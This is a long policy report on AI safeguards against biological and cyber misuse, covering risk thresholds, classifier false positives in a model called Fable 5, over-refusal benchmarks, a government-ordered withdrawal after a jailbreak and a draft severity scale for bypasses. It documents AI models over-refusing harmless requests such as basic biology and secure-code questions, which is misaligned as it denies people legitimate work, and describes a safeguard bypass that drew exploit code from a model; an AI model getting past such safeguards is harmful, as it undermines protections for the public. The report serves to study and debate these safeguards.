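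Researchers could estimate the chance of success at each stage of an attack and multiply the results. This would show why help at one stage may matter little. For example, if an attacker has a 50% chance of making a sound plan and a 1% chance of carrying it out, AI that guaranteed a sound plan would raise the overall chance of success only from 0.5% to 1%. Models already help a lot with the stages that depend on information, but practical skill and physical work still limit the others.

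That reassurance may not last, because specialised biological software and automated laboratories could lower the remaining barriers. Some stages can also be completed in more than one way, so a calculation based on only one route will understate the risk. Existing tests are not enough to determine how much this matters, because the expert trials that come closest to testing a whole attack are Anthropic's own, and outsiders cannot repeat them.

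Experts can estimate each stage, and a structured survey can clarify their disagreements, but nobody can check the estimates against attacks that have never happened. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what a future threshold would need. It would combine experts' estimates in many simulated scenarios, and would apply if AI help at the stages that now stop attackers raised the chance of success by more than a set multiple, such as two. Anterola and colleagues are right not to publish a figure before then. As the invented example shows, a figure published now would mostly reflect a guess about success rates, and readers might mistake it for a measurement.

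### What companies use instead

Developers have to decide about releases now, so they rely on capability thresholds, which replace expected harm with something easier to test. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of three leading companies:

| Company and date of policy | What crosses the cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and use of important flaws |
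| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No cyber threshold |

OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's wording is easier to test, but it doesn't account for what attackers could do without the model. Google DeepMind's wording compares the model with a world without generative AI, but the added harm is hard to estimate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the "High" threshold could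 also miss a model that makes human hackers far more effective before it automates their work.

Cyber thresholds also go out of date quickly. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that setting clear thresholds is "inherently difficult" because people keep finding new flaws and repairing old ones.

Anthropic never had a full cyber threshold. In its earlier policy, it recognised that a model able to enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks could pose serious risks, but left both the threshold and the safeguards undecided. It removed the cyber category in February 2026. Version 3.4, in effect since July, covers known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but still has no cyber threshold.

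In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" in cyber capability, which led to extra safeguards and a trusted-access programme. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, but no threshold in Anthropic's policy applied to it. Anthropic still limited the model to Project Glasswing's partners, a tighter restriction than OpenAI's. A company can therefore act cautiously without a threshold, but outsiders then can't predict what it will do next time or show that it has broken a commitment.

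Companies can also rewrite a threshold as their models approach it. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons covered "significant help" that Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models already gave. It considered the wording a poor match for the danger it had in mind. In May it changed the threshold to track that danger better, according to Anthropic (2026), and the test is now whether a model can replace scarce specialists. This may well be a better test, since a model can save a scientist time without making a new weapon feasible. But the new threshold is also harder to cross, and a company with a model to sell will struggle to convince others that it made the change only for accuracy.

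OpenAI's decision to rewrite its framework that August raises the same doubt. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the decision eleven days after OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" capability in Astra. But by then another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which was also a good reason to think the old rules were inadequate.

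In April 2026, Google DeepMind updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* to version 3.1, which adds "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains alongside the existing critical levels. A separate paper, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the addition welcome but argues that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

### How much risk is tolerable, and who decides?

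Thresholds determine when a company must add safeguards, but not how much risk may remain afterwards. OpenAI's framework, for example, bars the company from releasing a "High" model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and requires safeguards for a "Critical" model even during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

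Stelling and colleagues define a risk tolerance as the greatest risk a company will accept, stated as both a probability and a severity of harm. All 12 companies they assessed scored below 25% on defining one. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching a measurable condition. A company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, but without a stated tolerance, outsiders cannot tell what that level is or whether it has risen.

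*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) uses a simpler scheme. A "yellow line" gives early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger protections and controlled release. A "red line" marks an intolerable outcome, and if a model crosses it, the developer should suspend development or release until the risk has been reduced. The scheme makes the required response clear, but someone still has to decide where to draw the lines and how certain to be that a model has crossed one.

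Probability and severity both matter because many small harms and one rare disaster can have the same average. In the invented example, AI raises expected deaths to 300 a year, but this figure comes from about a 3% chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. A society might tolerate 300 separate accidental deaths a year from a useful technology and still refuse that risk. The California and New York laws define how severe a catastrophe must be but set no maximum probability.

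For now, AI companies mostly decide for themselves which risks and safeguards are acceptable. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for its safety policy normally approve each risk report, which must explain whether the benefits of the company's models justify their risks. At OpenAI, a group of its own leaders recommends safeguards. Developers know their models best and can act quickly, but they also earn money from releasing them, and most of the people who might die in a pandemic have no say in the decision.

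Governments have more right to set the limit but do not yet have the means to apply it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a federal system that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. A government agency would evaluate the most advanced models before release, but it could not block them, and a developer could release a model if the agency missed its deadline. The proposal also does not define "severe risk". Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Khan points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring even cyber and biological capabilities, and that under OpenAI's plan the agency would develop them together with the companies it evaluates.

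An elected government should set the limit, because the public bears the risk. Until better measurements exist, officials would have to use judgement, much as companies do now, but they could explain their decisions publicly and voters could hold them responsible. Current state law does less. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework, which gives the developer a reason to keep its promises but also to make them vague.

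### What to score a policy on

Preventing harm is the main reason to have a safeguard, but the amount of harm prevented is too uncertain to be the only measure. A policy should receive a separate score for each of the following, because a single total could rate a policy well for placing little burden on users even if any determined attacker can get around it.

- Added harm prevented: how much AI-assisted harm the policy removes, after allowing for attackers who switch to another model or method. The estimate should be a range, and its authors should identify which inputs they measured and which they guessed.
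- Robustness: how well the policy holds up against people who are trying to defeat it. Evaluators need to know how often jailbreaks succeed, how many impostors pass identity checks, how often criminals take over approved accounts, and how well the company protects its model's weights.
- Cost to legitimate users: how many harmless requests the policy blocks and what those users lose as a result, including work they abandon or never begin.
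- Effect on defenders: whether people who repair software or prepare for epidemics can still use the model. A restriction that delays attackers by one month and defenders by three could leave the public less safe.
- Reversibility: whether a developer can relax a rule that proves too strict, or withdraw a model that people misuse. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers misuse of models offered through a company's service relatively low-stakes, because small-scale misuse would probably come to light first and the company could then withdraw the model. That is reasonable for most hacking but much less so for a contagious pathogen, where the first misuse anyone notices could be an epidemic. Nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.
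- Whether outsiders can check it: whether independent experts can see enough evidence to disagree with the company. Anthropic's policy guarantees an outside review only if a risk report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. When only the developer can measure how well a safeguard works, the public has good reason to give it less credit.

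## What do safeguards cost honest users?

The obvious first measure of a safeguard's burden on legitimate users is the number of harmless requests it blocks. For a classifier, that number depends partly on its accuracy, but more on how few users are attackers.

### Two errors and a base rate

Besides false positives, a classifier produces false negatives, which are harmful requests that it lets through. Many classifiers score each request for how dangerous it looks, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking begins. Lowering this cut-off catches more attackers but also blocks more honest users such as students, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both kinds of error, the developer has to improve the scoring itself, for instance with clearer rules or better training examples.

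Because attackers are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 biology requests, of which 10 are malicious, and its classifier blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 2% of the rest. It blocks about 10 malicious requests and about 20,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in 2,000 is malicious.

The developer could cut the false alarms by 85% in two ways. The figures are again invented, and the second row assumes that a higher cut-off reduces to 80% the share of malicious requests caught.

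| Classifier | False alarms | Malicious requests missed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 20,000 | 0.1 |
| Same classifier with a higher cut-off | about 3,000 | 2 |
| Better classifier | about 3,000 | 0.1 |

Even the better classifier raises 300 false alarms for every true one. To bring that ratio down to one to one, it would have to wrongly block no more than one harmless request in 100,000.

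Even 20,000 false alarms can be worth it if the harm prevented is large enough. If each one costs a user $5 in lost time, the total is $100,000. If the safeguard also catches 10 malicious requests, each catch has to prevent at least $10,000 of expected harm to justify that cost. A request with a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a $10 billion disaster meets that threshold. But if the false alarms block researchers who each lose $500 worth of work, the chance has to be at least one in 10,000. These figures also assume that a blocked attacker gives up instead of switching to another model.

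### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with unusually strict classifiers. Its earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it no longer relied on that narrow approach because it was concerned that well-resourced groups might seek help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at practical science. Models of this class had outperformed specialised software on a gene-therapy task without any training for it.

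Fable 5 therefore passed most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user each time. Even so, fewer than 5% of all sessions in Anthropic's early data switched to the weaker model.

Many of the false positives were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, as a safety margin. The margin makes harmful requests less likely to slip through. It also limits the damage from a minor jailbreak, because someone who gets only slightly past the boundary reaches material that is very unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Dianne Penn, a head of product at the company, called the settings "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*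 and acknowledged that some legitimate science and security work would go to the weaker model.

Biologists soon found that the safeguards also caught harmless requests. Silicon Canals reports that when journalists tested Fable 5, it handed over the question "What are mitochondria", along with questions about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported that the classifier was triggered in sessions where the only input was "Hello". The classifier may have been reacting to something other than the message. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the cyber checks on a later model, Claude Opus 5, cover everything the model reads, including memory and files. In July the biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reported that its writer still could not get Fable 5 to do anything related to biology, including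 interpreting some laboratory measurements.

Security researchers had similar complaints. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force said the model rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Matt Suiche, who works at an AI security start-up, found that asking for secure code was enough to get a user downgraded, even though secure code makes attacks harder. According to AIChief, he still thought the strictness was understandable so early on. Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a government order had taken it offline. By Anthropic's own account, the model's new cyber classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

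These reports show that the problem was real but not how common it was, because people post about surprising refusals and not about ordinary answers. A small pseudonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked all 15 in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. It blocked none in computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

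With only 15 questions on each subject, the higher block rate for school biology than for virology could easily be chance, though the author thought it was revealing. The test is also weak evidence of how accurately the classifier followed its instructions, since Anthropic had chosen to block most biology. It does confirm how broad that choice was, as the blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes.

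### How a 5% average can hide a blocked profession

The average interruption rate across all sessions is a poor measure of how a safeguard affects any one group of users. Suppose a hypothetical service has 100,000 sessions, 2,000 of them by biologists. If the safeguard interrupts all of the biologists' sessions and 2% of the rest, it interrupts 3,960 sessions, or about 4%. The company can truthfully report that 96% of sessions are unaffected, even though every biologist finds the model unusable for work.

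When Anthropic announced the 5% figure, it also said that most biology and chemistry requests would fall back. But news reports and later debate can easily repeat the average without that explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that a different restriction on Fable 5 weakened its help to some AI researchers without telling them, and that Anthropic estimated it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A burden that falls on one small profession will always look small as a share of all use, so developers should also publish the rate for each field of work.

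Counting sessions also treats a student's single question and a scientist's day-long analysis as equal, although an interruption disrupts much more work for the scientist. Small error rates also add up in long automated jobs. If each step has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a 50-step job has only a 36% chance of finishing without one.

The result of a block also depends on how a customer uses the model. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker model answered automatically. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that customers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got no answer to a flagged request unless they had switched on the fallback.

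### The August revision

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Over several weeks, staff had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content. They described harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. People could then get help much more often with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks.

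The revision narrowed the safety margin and, by Anthropic's account, made the classifier better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. Only the second change avoids the trade-off between blocking harmless requests and missing harmful ones. Anthropic said it had checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement did not include the number of such requests the classifier now missed or its false-positive rate. An 85% cut in fallbacks is a large improvement, but it does not show what share of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

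Professional researchers gained much less. Fable 5 continued to pass requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The classifier identifies these subjects correctly, and Anthropic has decided that they are too dangerous to open to everyone. More accurate classification would not help a virologist whose honest request looks the same as a dishonest one.

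The current version keeps much the same division. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that many biology and cybersecurity queries still go to less capable models, and that teams can apply for verification if this hinders their legitimate work.

### What outside tests have found

Several groups have measured over-blocking across many models. Their results differ widely, partly because they disagree about what a model ought to refuse.

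Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models the same 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in groups of three, with nearly the same task but a different protein, ranging from a harmless human one to one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The researchers also wrote 15 plainly harmful requests, which any well-designed model should refuse. The table combines the results for these 15 requests with benign-request results from a leaderboard run by the researchers' company, Applied Scientific Intelligence.

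| Model | Plainly harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 32% |

The table suggests that a model can refuse obviously dangerous requests, which are the easy case, without refusing a third of harmless ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test that also covers dual-use knowledge that models should give to verified researchers but not to the general public. On that test, according to *Five Things*, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every benign request but refused only 49% of the requests it should have refused. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 82% of the benign requests and refused 95% of the others. Whether Gemini looks well balanced or too permissive therefore depends on how much dual-use knowledge the testers think the public should have.

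*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on longer data-analysis tasks. It used 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented ones that looked ordinary but concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and supporting software, refusal rates ran from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Most combinations refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. The companies' outer filters caused most of the refusals, usually before the model could examine the task. GPT-5.5's filter, for example, stopped 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%.

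The design exaggerates this contrast. The authors wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid alarming words, such as the names of toxins, while the routine tasks often contained them, so a filter that reacts to vocabulary was bound to do badly. The figures show that such filters have a real weakness, but we can't tell from them how often an ordinary biologist would be refused. The authors also say that the routine tasks are not perfectly safe and that a cautious developer might reasonably refuse some of them.

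The biotechnology company LatchBio, which helped build that benchmark, then used part of it to test six classifiers that anyone can download. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* covers 40 routine and 33 hazardous tasks. LatchBio ran each classifier three times on every task and used the majority result. The best performer, Llama Guard 4, caught 76% of the hazardous tasks but refused 55% of the routine ones. Another, gpt-oss-safeguard, caught 24% of the hazardous tasks and refused 28% of the routine ones, so it did no better than blocking at random.

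Most classifiers refused legitimate tasks, including work on a method for controlling malaria in mosquitoes and a diagnostic test for Ebola. The reasons given were often absurd, as when one classifier labelled the malaria work "Sexual Content".

These results are a poor guide to commercial safeguards. The six classifiers mostly screen for general misconduct, not specialised biology, and they had to read raw data without any software to analyse it. A company such as Anthropic also checks the model's answers. LatchBio acknowledges most of these limits. Its figures for Nemotron, one of the six, are also inconsistent with each other.

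Some of the groups reporting over-blocking may have a stake in the findings. Weidener and colleagues work for a company and say they have met these refusals in practice. LatchBio runs a platform on which AI agents do biological analysis, so it would benefit if developers loosened their filters. LatchBio and its co-authors have kept most of the benchmark private for security reasons, which is sensible but prevents readers from checking whether the "routine" tasks were as harmless as claimed. SecureBio works to prevent biological attacks and has no obvious reason to exaggerate over-blocking, yet it too found that the stricter model refused nearly a fifth of harmless requests. Over-blocking is therefore well established, but nobody outside the companies has a reliable estimate of how often it happens in everyday use.

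### Costs that no refusal rate captures

The most serious harm safeguards might do is delay new medicines. Anthropic reported that its own protein designers used Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Nine of the 14 proteins they worked on yielded strong drug candidates. If outside scientists could do the same, keeping the model from them would lead to deaths. For instance, if a treatment that saves 1,000 people a year arrived two months late, about 167 people would die who could have been saved.

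No published evidence shows that a classifier has delayed a treatment. Designing a drug candidate is only one stage of development, and patient trials take years however fast the design was. The loss is hard to detect because nobody records an experiment that a scientist never thought to try. The restriction also gives Anthropic an advantage over the scientists it blocks. The company plans to develop its own drugs, according to *Five Things*, and its staff can use the unrestricted model.

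In cybersecurity, safeguards hinder the people who protect systems. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for reporting software flaws, argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. Meanwhile, attackers can use open-weight or foreign models, and most organisations that need help will never qualify for special access. Moussouris runs a security company and wants broad access for defenders, but the complaint is consistent with Anthropic's own statement about the new classifier.

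The size of this loss depends on how well the weaker model can do the task. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws as Fable 5 in the work that led to the new classifier. A defender with such a task loses little by falling back to Opus 4.8, but blocking Fable 5 from doing it also does little to protect anyone. The loss is greater on difficult work, where Fable 5 is clearly better and an attacker would also gain most from using it.

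Some users leave. A researcher who builds AI models of genomes commented on Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, "I won't even try to talk to Fable". The count of blocked requests doesn't include people who never ask, so a fallback rate can fall either because the safeguard improved or because biologists went elsewhere.

Honest scientists have plenty of other models to choose from, some of them poorly guarded. In tests by Weidener and colleagues, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused plainly harmful requests in only one of 75 attempts. When honest scientists move to such models, the original developer loses their business and some of its ability to spot misuse, because it can no longer compare suspicious accounts with their normal research. If a dangerous user moves too, there may be nobody monitoring them.

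Honest users also give up some privacy, even if a classifier never blocks them. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to look for attacks spread over many requests. It says that it does not train models on this data and that it logs every time an employee views it.

### Was the alternative a later release?

Anthropic defends the broad block by saying that a precise classifier takes time to build. It said in August that waiting for one would have delayed the whole Fable 5 release by "weeks or months". Penn gave the same reason at launch, telling Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the company wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could.

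The argument is good for most users. A programmer or a historian got a better model in June and rarely triggered the classifier. Even a blocked biologist was no worse off than the day before, since Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's strongest generally available model until then, but the biologist was much worse off than the people who could use the new model. Waiting would have removed that inequality by making those people worse off.

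But biologists still faced a delay. Students and patients waited 59 days for the August revision, including more than two weeks when nobody could use the model, and professional virologists were still waiting after it. The defence justifies a broad block for a short time, but it weakens the longer the block lasts.

It also leaves out a third option, which Anthropic used for cybersecurity. On the day Fable 5 came out, selected defenders could already use Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic had no equivalent ready for biologists and promised a small programme "in the coming weeks". Preparing that programme before the launch would have spared some researchers the wait without delaying anyone else.

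## How serious must a bypass be before a model is withdrawn?

Some people will get past any safeguard, so a developer needs a plan for responding. It can retrain a classifier, send more requests to a weaker model, limit the product to vetted customers or take it offline. In June 2026 Fable 5 went offline three days after its release, under pressure from the US government, because of a bypass that Anthropic considered minor. There was no agreed measure of severity to settle the dispute.

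### The executive order of 2 June

A week before the release, President Trump signed an executive order on the most capable AI models. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up two measures concerning cyber capabilities.

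The executive order called for a classified benchmarking process to measure what models can do, and for a voluntary arrangement with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the secrecy makes that threshold hard for outsiders to debate. Under the voluntary arrangement, a company can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Officials may not treat this part of the order as authority for compulsory licensing.

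Even a finished system would not have covered a bypass discovered after release. The benchmarks measure a model's abilities rather than weaknesses in its safeguards, early access comes before release, and the order contains no procedure for bypasses discovered later. Anthropic also released Fable 5 on 9 June, before the agencies' 1 August deadline for building the system.

### From release to restoration

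On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few Project Glasswing partners. A source close to the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that Anthropic had notified the government several times beforehand and that officials had not objected.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about its researchers' report of a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly met officials including the Treasury secretary, and President Trump approved the decision to restrict access, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity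 weaknesses*.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions. A letter followed at about 5:30 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model. The requirement covered transfers to any foreign person anywhere in the world, even an Anthropic employee. The letter did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone.

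On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations that included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

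### What the two sides dispute

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same work on weaker models. Models including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work and to none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

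Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who read Amazon's report, largely agreed. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, and that all AI models need to be able to help defenders in this way. She is well qualified to judge the report, though Anthropic showed it to her.

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is a government testing body within the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls.

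The government has explained much less in public. According to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, Reuters obtained Lutnick's letter and reported his concern that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. That concern applies to any very capable model and does not explain what made this bypass dangerous. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* records Anthropic's complaint at the time that the directive lacked specifics. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which is too vague to show what standard the model had failed or later met.

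Officials also objected to how Anthropic had behaved. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the bypass and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* relays his account, along with a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor's sources were unnamed, and the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness." An Amazon spokesperson would not discuss the matter, saying only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it keeps the details private.

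The government's best argument is that nobody could be sure on 12 June whether a small breach would lead to a larger one. Anthropic itself says that the underlying model finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. A pause of a few days, while testers checked how far the bypass went, would have been defensible. The argument is weaker for an 18-day suspension, and weaker still for Mythos 5, because its approved users already had the model with fewer safeguards and did not need a bypass.

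Export controls were also a poor fit for the problem. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while security teams in allied countries and any foreign engineers at Anthropic working on the repair would have lost access. The bypass looks minor on the public evidence, although most of that evidence comes from Anthropic. Even if the Semafor report is correct, it does not show that the group gained anything a weaker model could not have provided.

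### Why only Anthropic?

An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not considered national security threats because none surpassed the level of Mythos. Any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration. One person familiar with the events called this "a de-facto licensing regime", ten days after an executive order disclaimed any licensing authority.

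The two are legally compatible because the disclaimer covers only part of the order. Commerce most likely relied on a 2018 export-control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The law lets the department send a company a private letter saying that it needs a licence, and officials have regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

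Some observers suspected that a grudge influenced the June decision. Bove recounts that the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. There is no public proof of a connection, but without a published standard, officials could not show that they would have treated another company the same way.

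### A scale for severity

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed a common scale for rating bypasses, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. A draft was public by 4 July, when Mitchell (2026) described it in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. Its model is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

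Anthropic's draft covers only cyber misuse and has four scores:

- Capability gain: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models. The top score is for expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth: how many targets and kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores zero.
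- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with AI someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential can score zero.

Assessors add up the scores and convert the total into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is CJS-0. Assessors may never lower the calculated level, but they may raise it, for example if the bypass has revealed a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to fix it.

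Two hypothetical cases show how much the decision to withdraw a model depends on capability gain. In both, the bypass works on the first attempt and is already on a public forum.

| | Narrow bypass | Universal bypass |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker gets | One flaw in one program, which free models also find | Expert-level help with most kinds of attack on most targets |
| Capability gain | Zero | Highest |
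| Breadth | Zero | Highest |
| Ease of weaponization | Highest | Highest |
| Discoverability | Highest | Highest |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

If no other tool could find the flaw that the narrow bypass exposes, the bypass's level could be above zero, and assessors could raise it further if hospitals everywhere used the flawed program. If a trusted researcher had reported the universal bypass privately, its discoverability score could fall to zero. The technique would be just as powerful, but the developer would have more time to block it before criminals learned of it.

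Based on Anthropic's own test results, the Amazon bypass would score zero or close to it for capability gain. The bypass that took Anthropic's best product offline would therefore probably count as trivial on a scale that Anthropic helped write. The scale may still be right, because the most important thing to know about a bypass is what an attacker gains from it, but someone other than the developer should do the scoring.

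The baseline for measuring capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw made public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to find it that month would have been serious, since the example assumes that no other tool could. Today every scanner detects it, so the same bypass would score zero. That is reasonable for a flaw everyone knows about, but the score would also fall if a competitor released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, even though attackers would then have more help than before. Measuring marginal risk against the latest models has the same drawback. The research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the cost of reliably breaking safeguards differed more than a hundredfold among four leading models. A scale that uses the least protected model as its baseline could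 make bypasses of the others look harmless.

### What the scale leaves out

None of the four scores directly measures who the victims would be. Assessors can consider severe consequences when they give the top score for capability gain or raise the final level. Otherwise, a bypass useful for attacking small shops could get the same rating as one useful for attacking hospitals. The scale also does not estimate how many people would use the technique or how soon account monitoring would catch them, so it cannot give the expected harm.

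It also does not count the people a withdrawal would hurt. Suppose a bypass adds $1 million a day in expected damage until the developer fixes it, and five million users would each lose $1 a day without the model. Withdrawal would cost five times as much as it prevented. If the developer could instead send all security requests to a weaker model, at a tenth of the cost to users, that would prevent twice as much harm as it caused. The June directive did not allow such a restriction because its licence requirement applied to the whole model.

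The scale also doesn't determine when a developer should withdraw a model. For the most severe bypasses, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to start "deploying preliminary mitigations" as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Those mitigations could range from a new filter to a shutdown.

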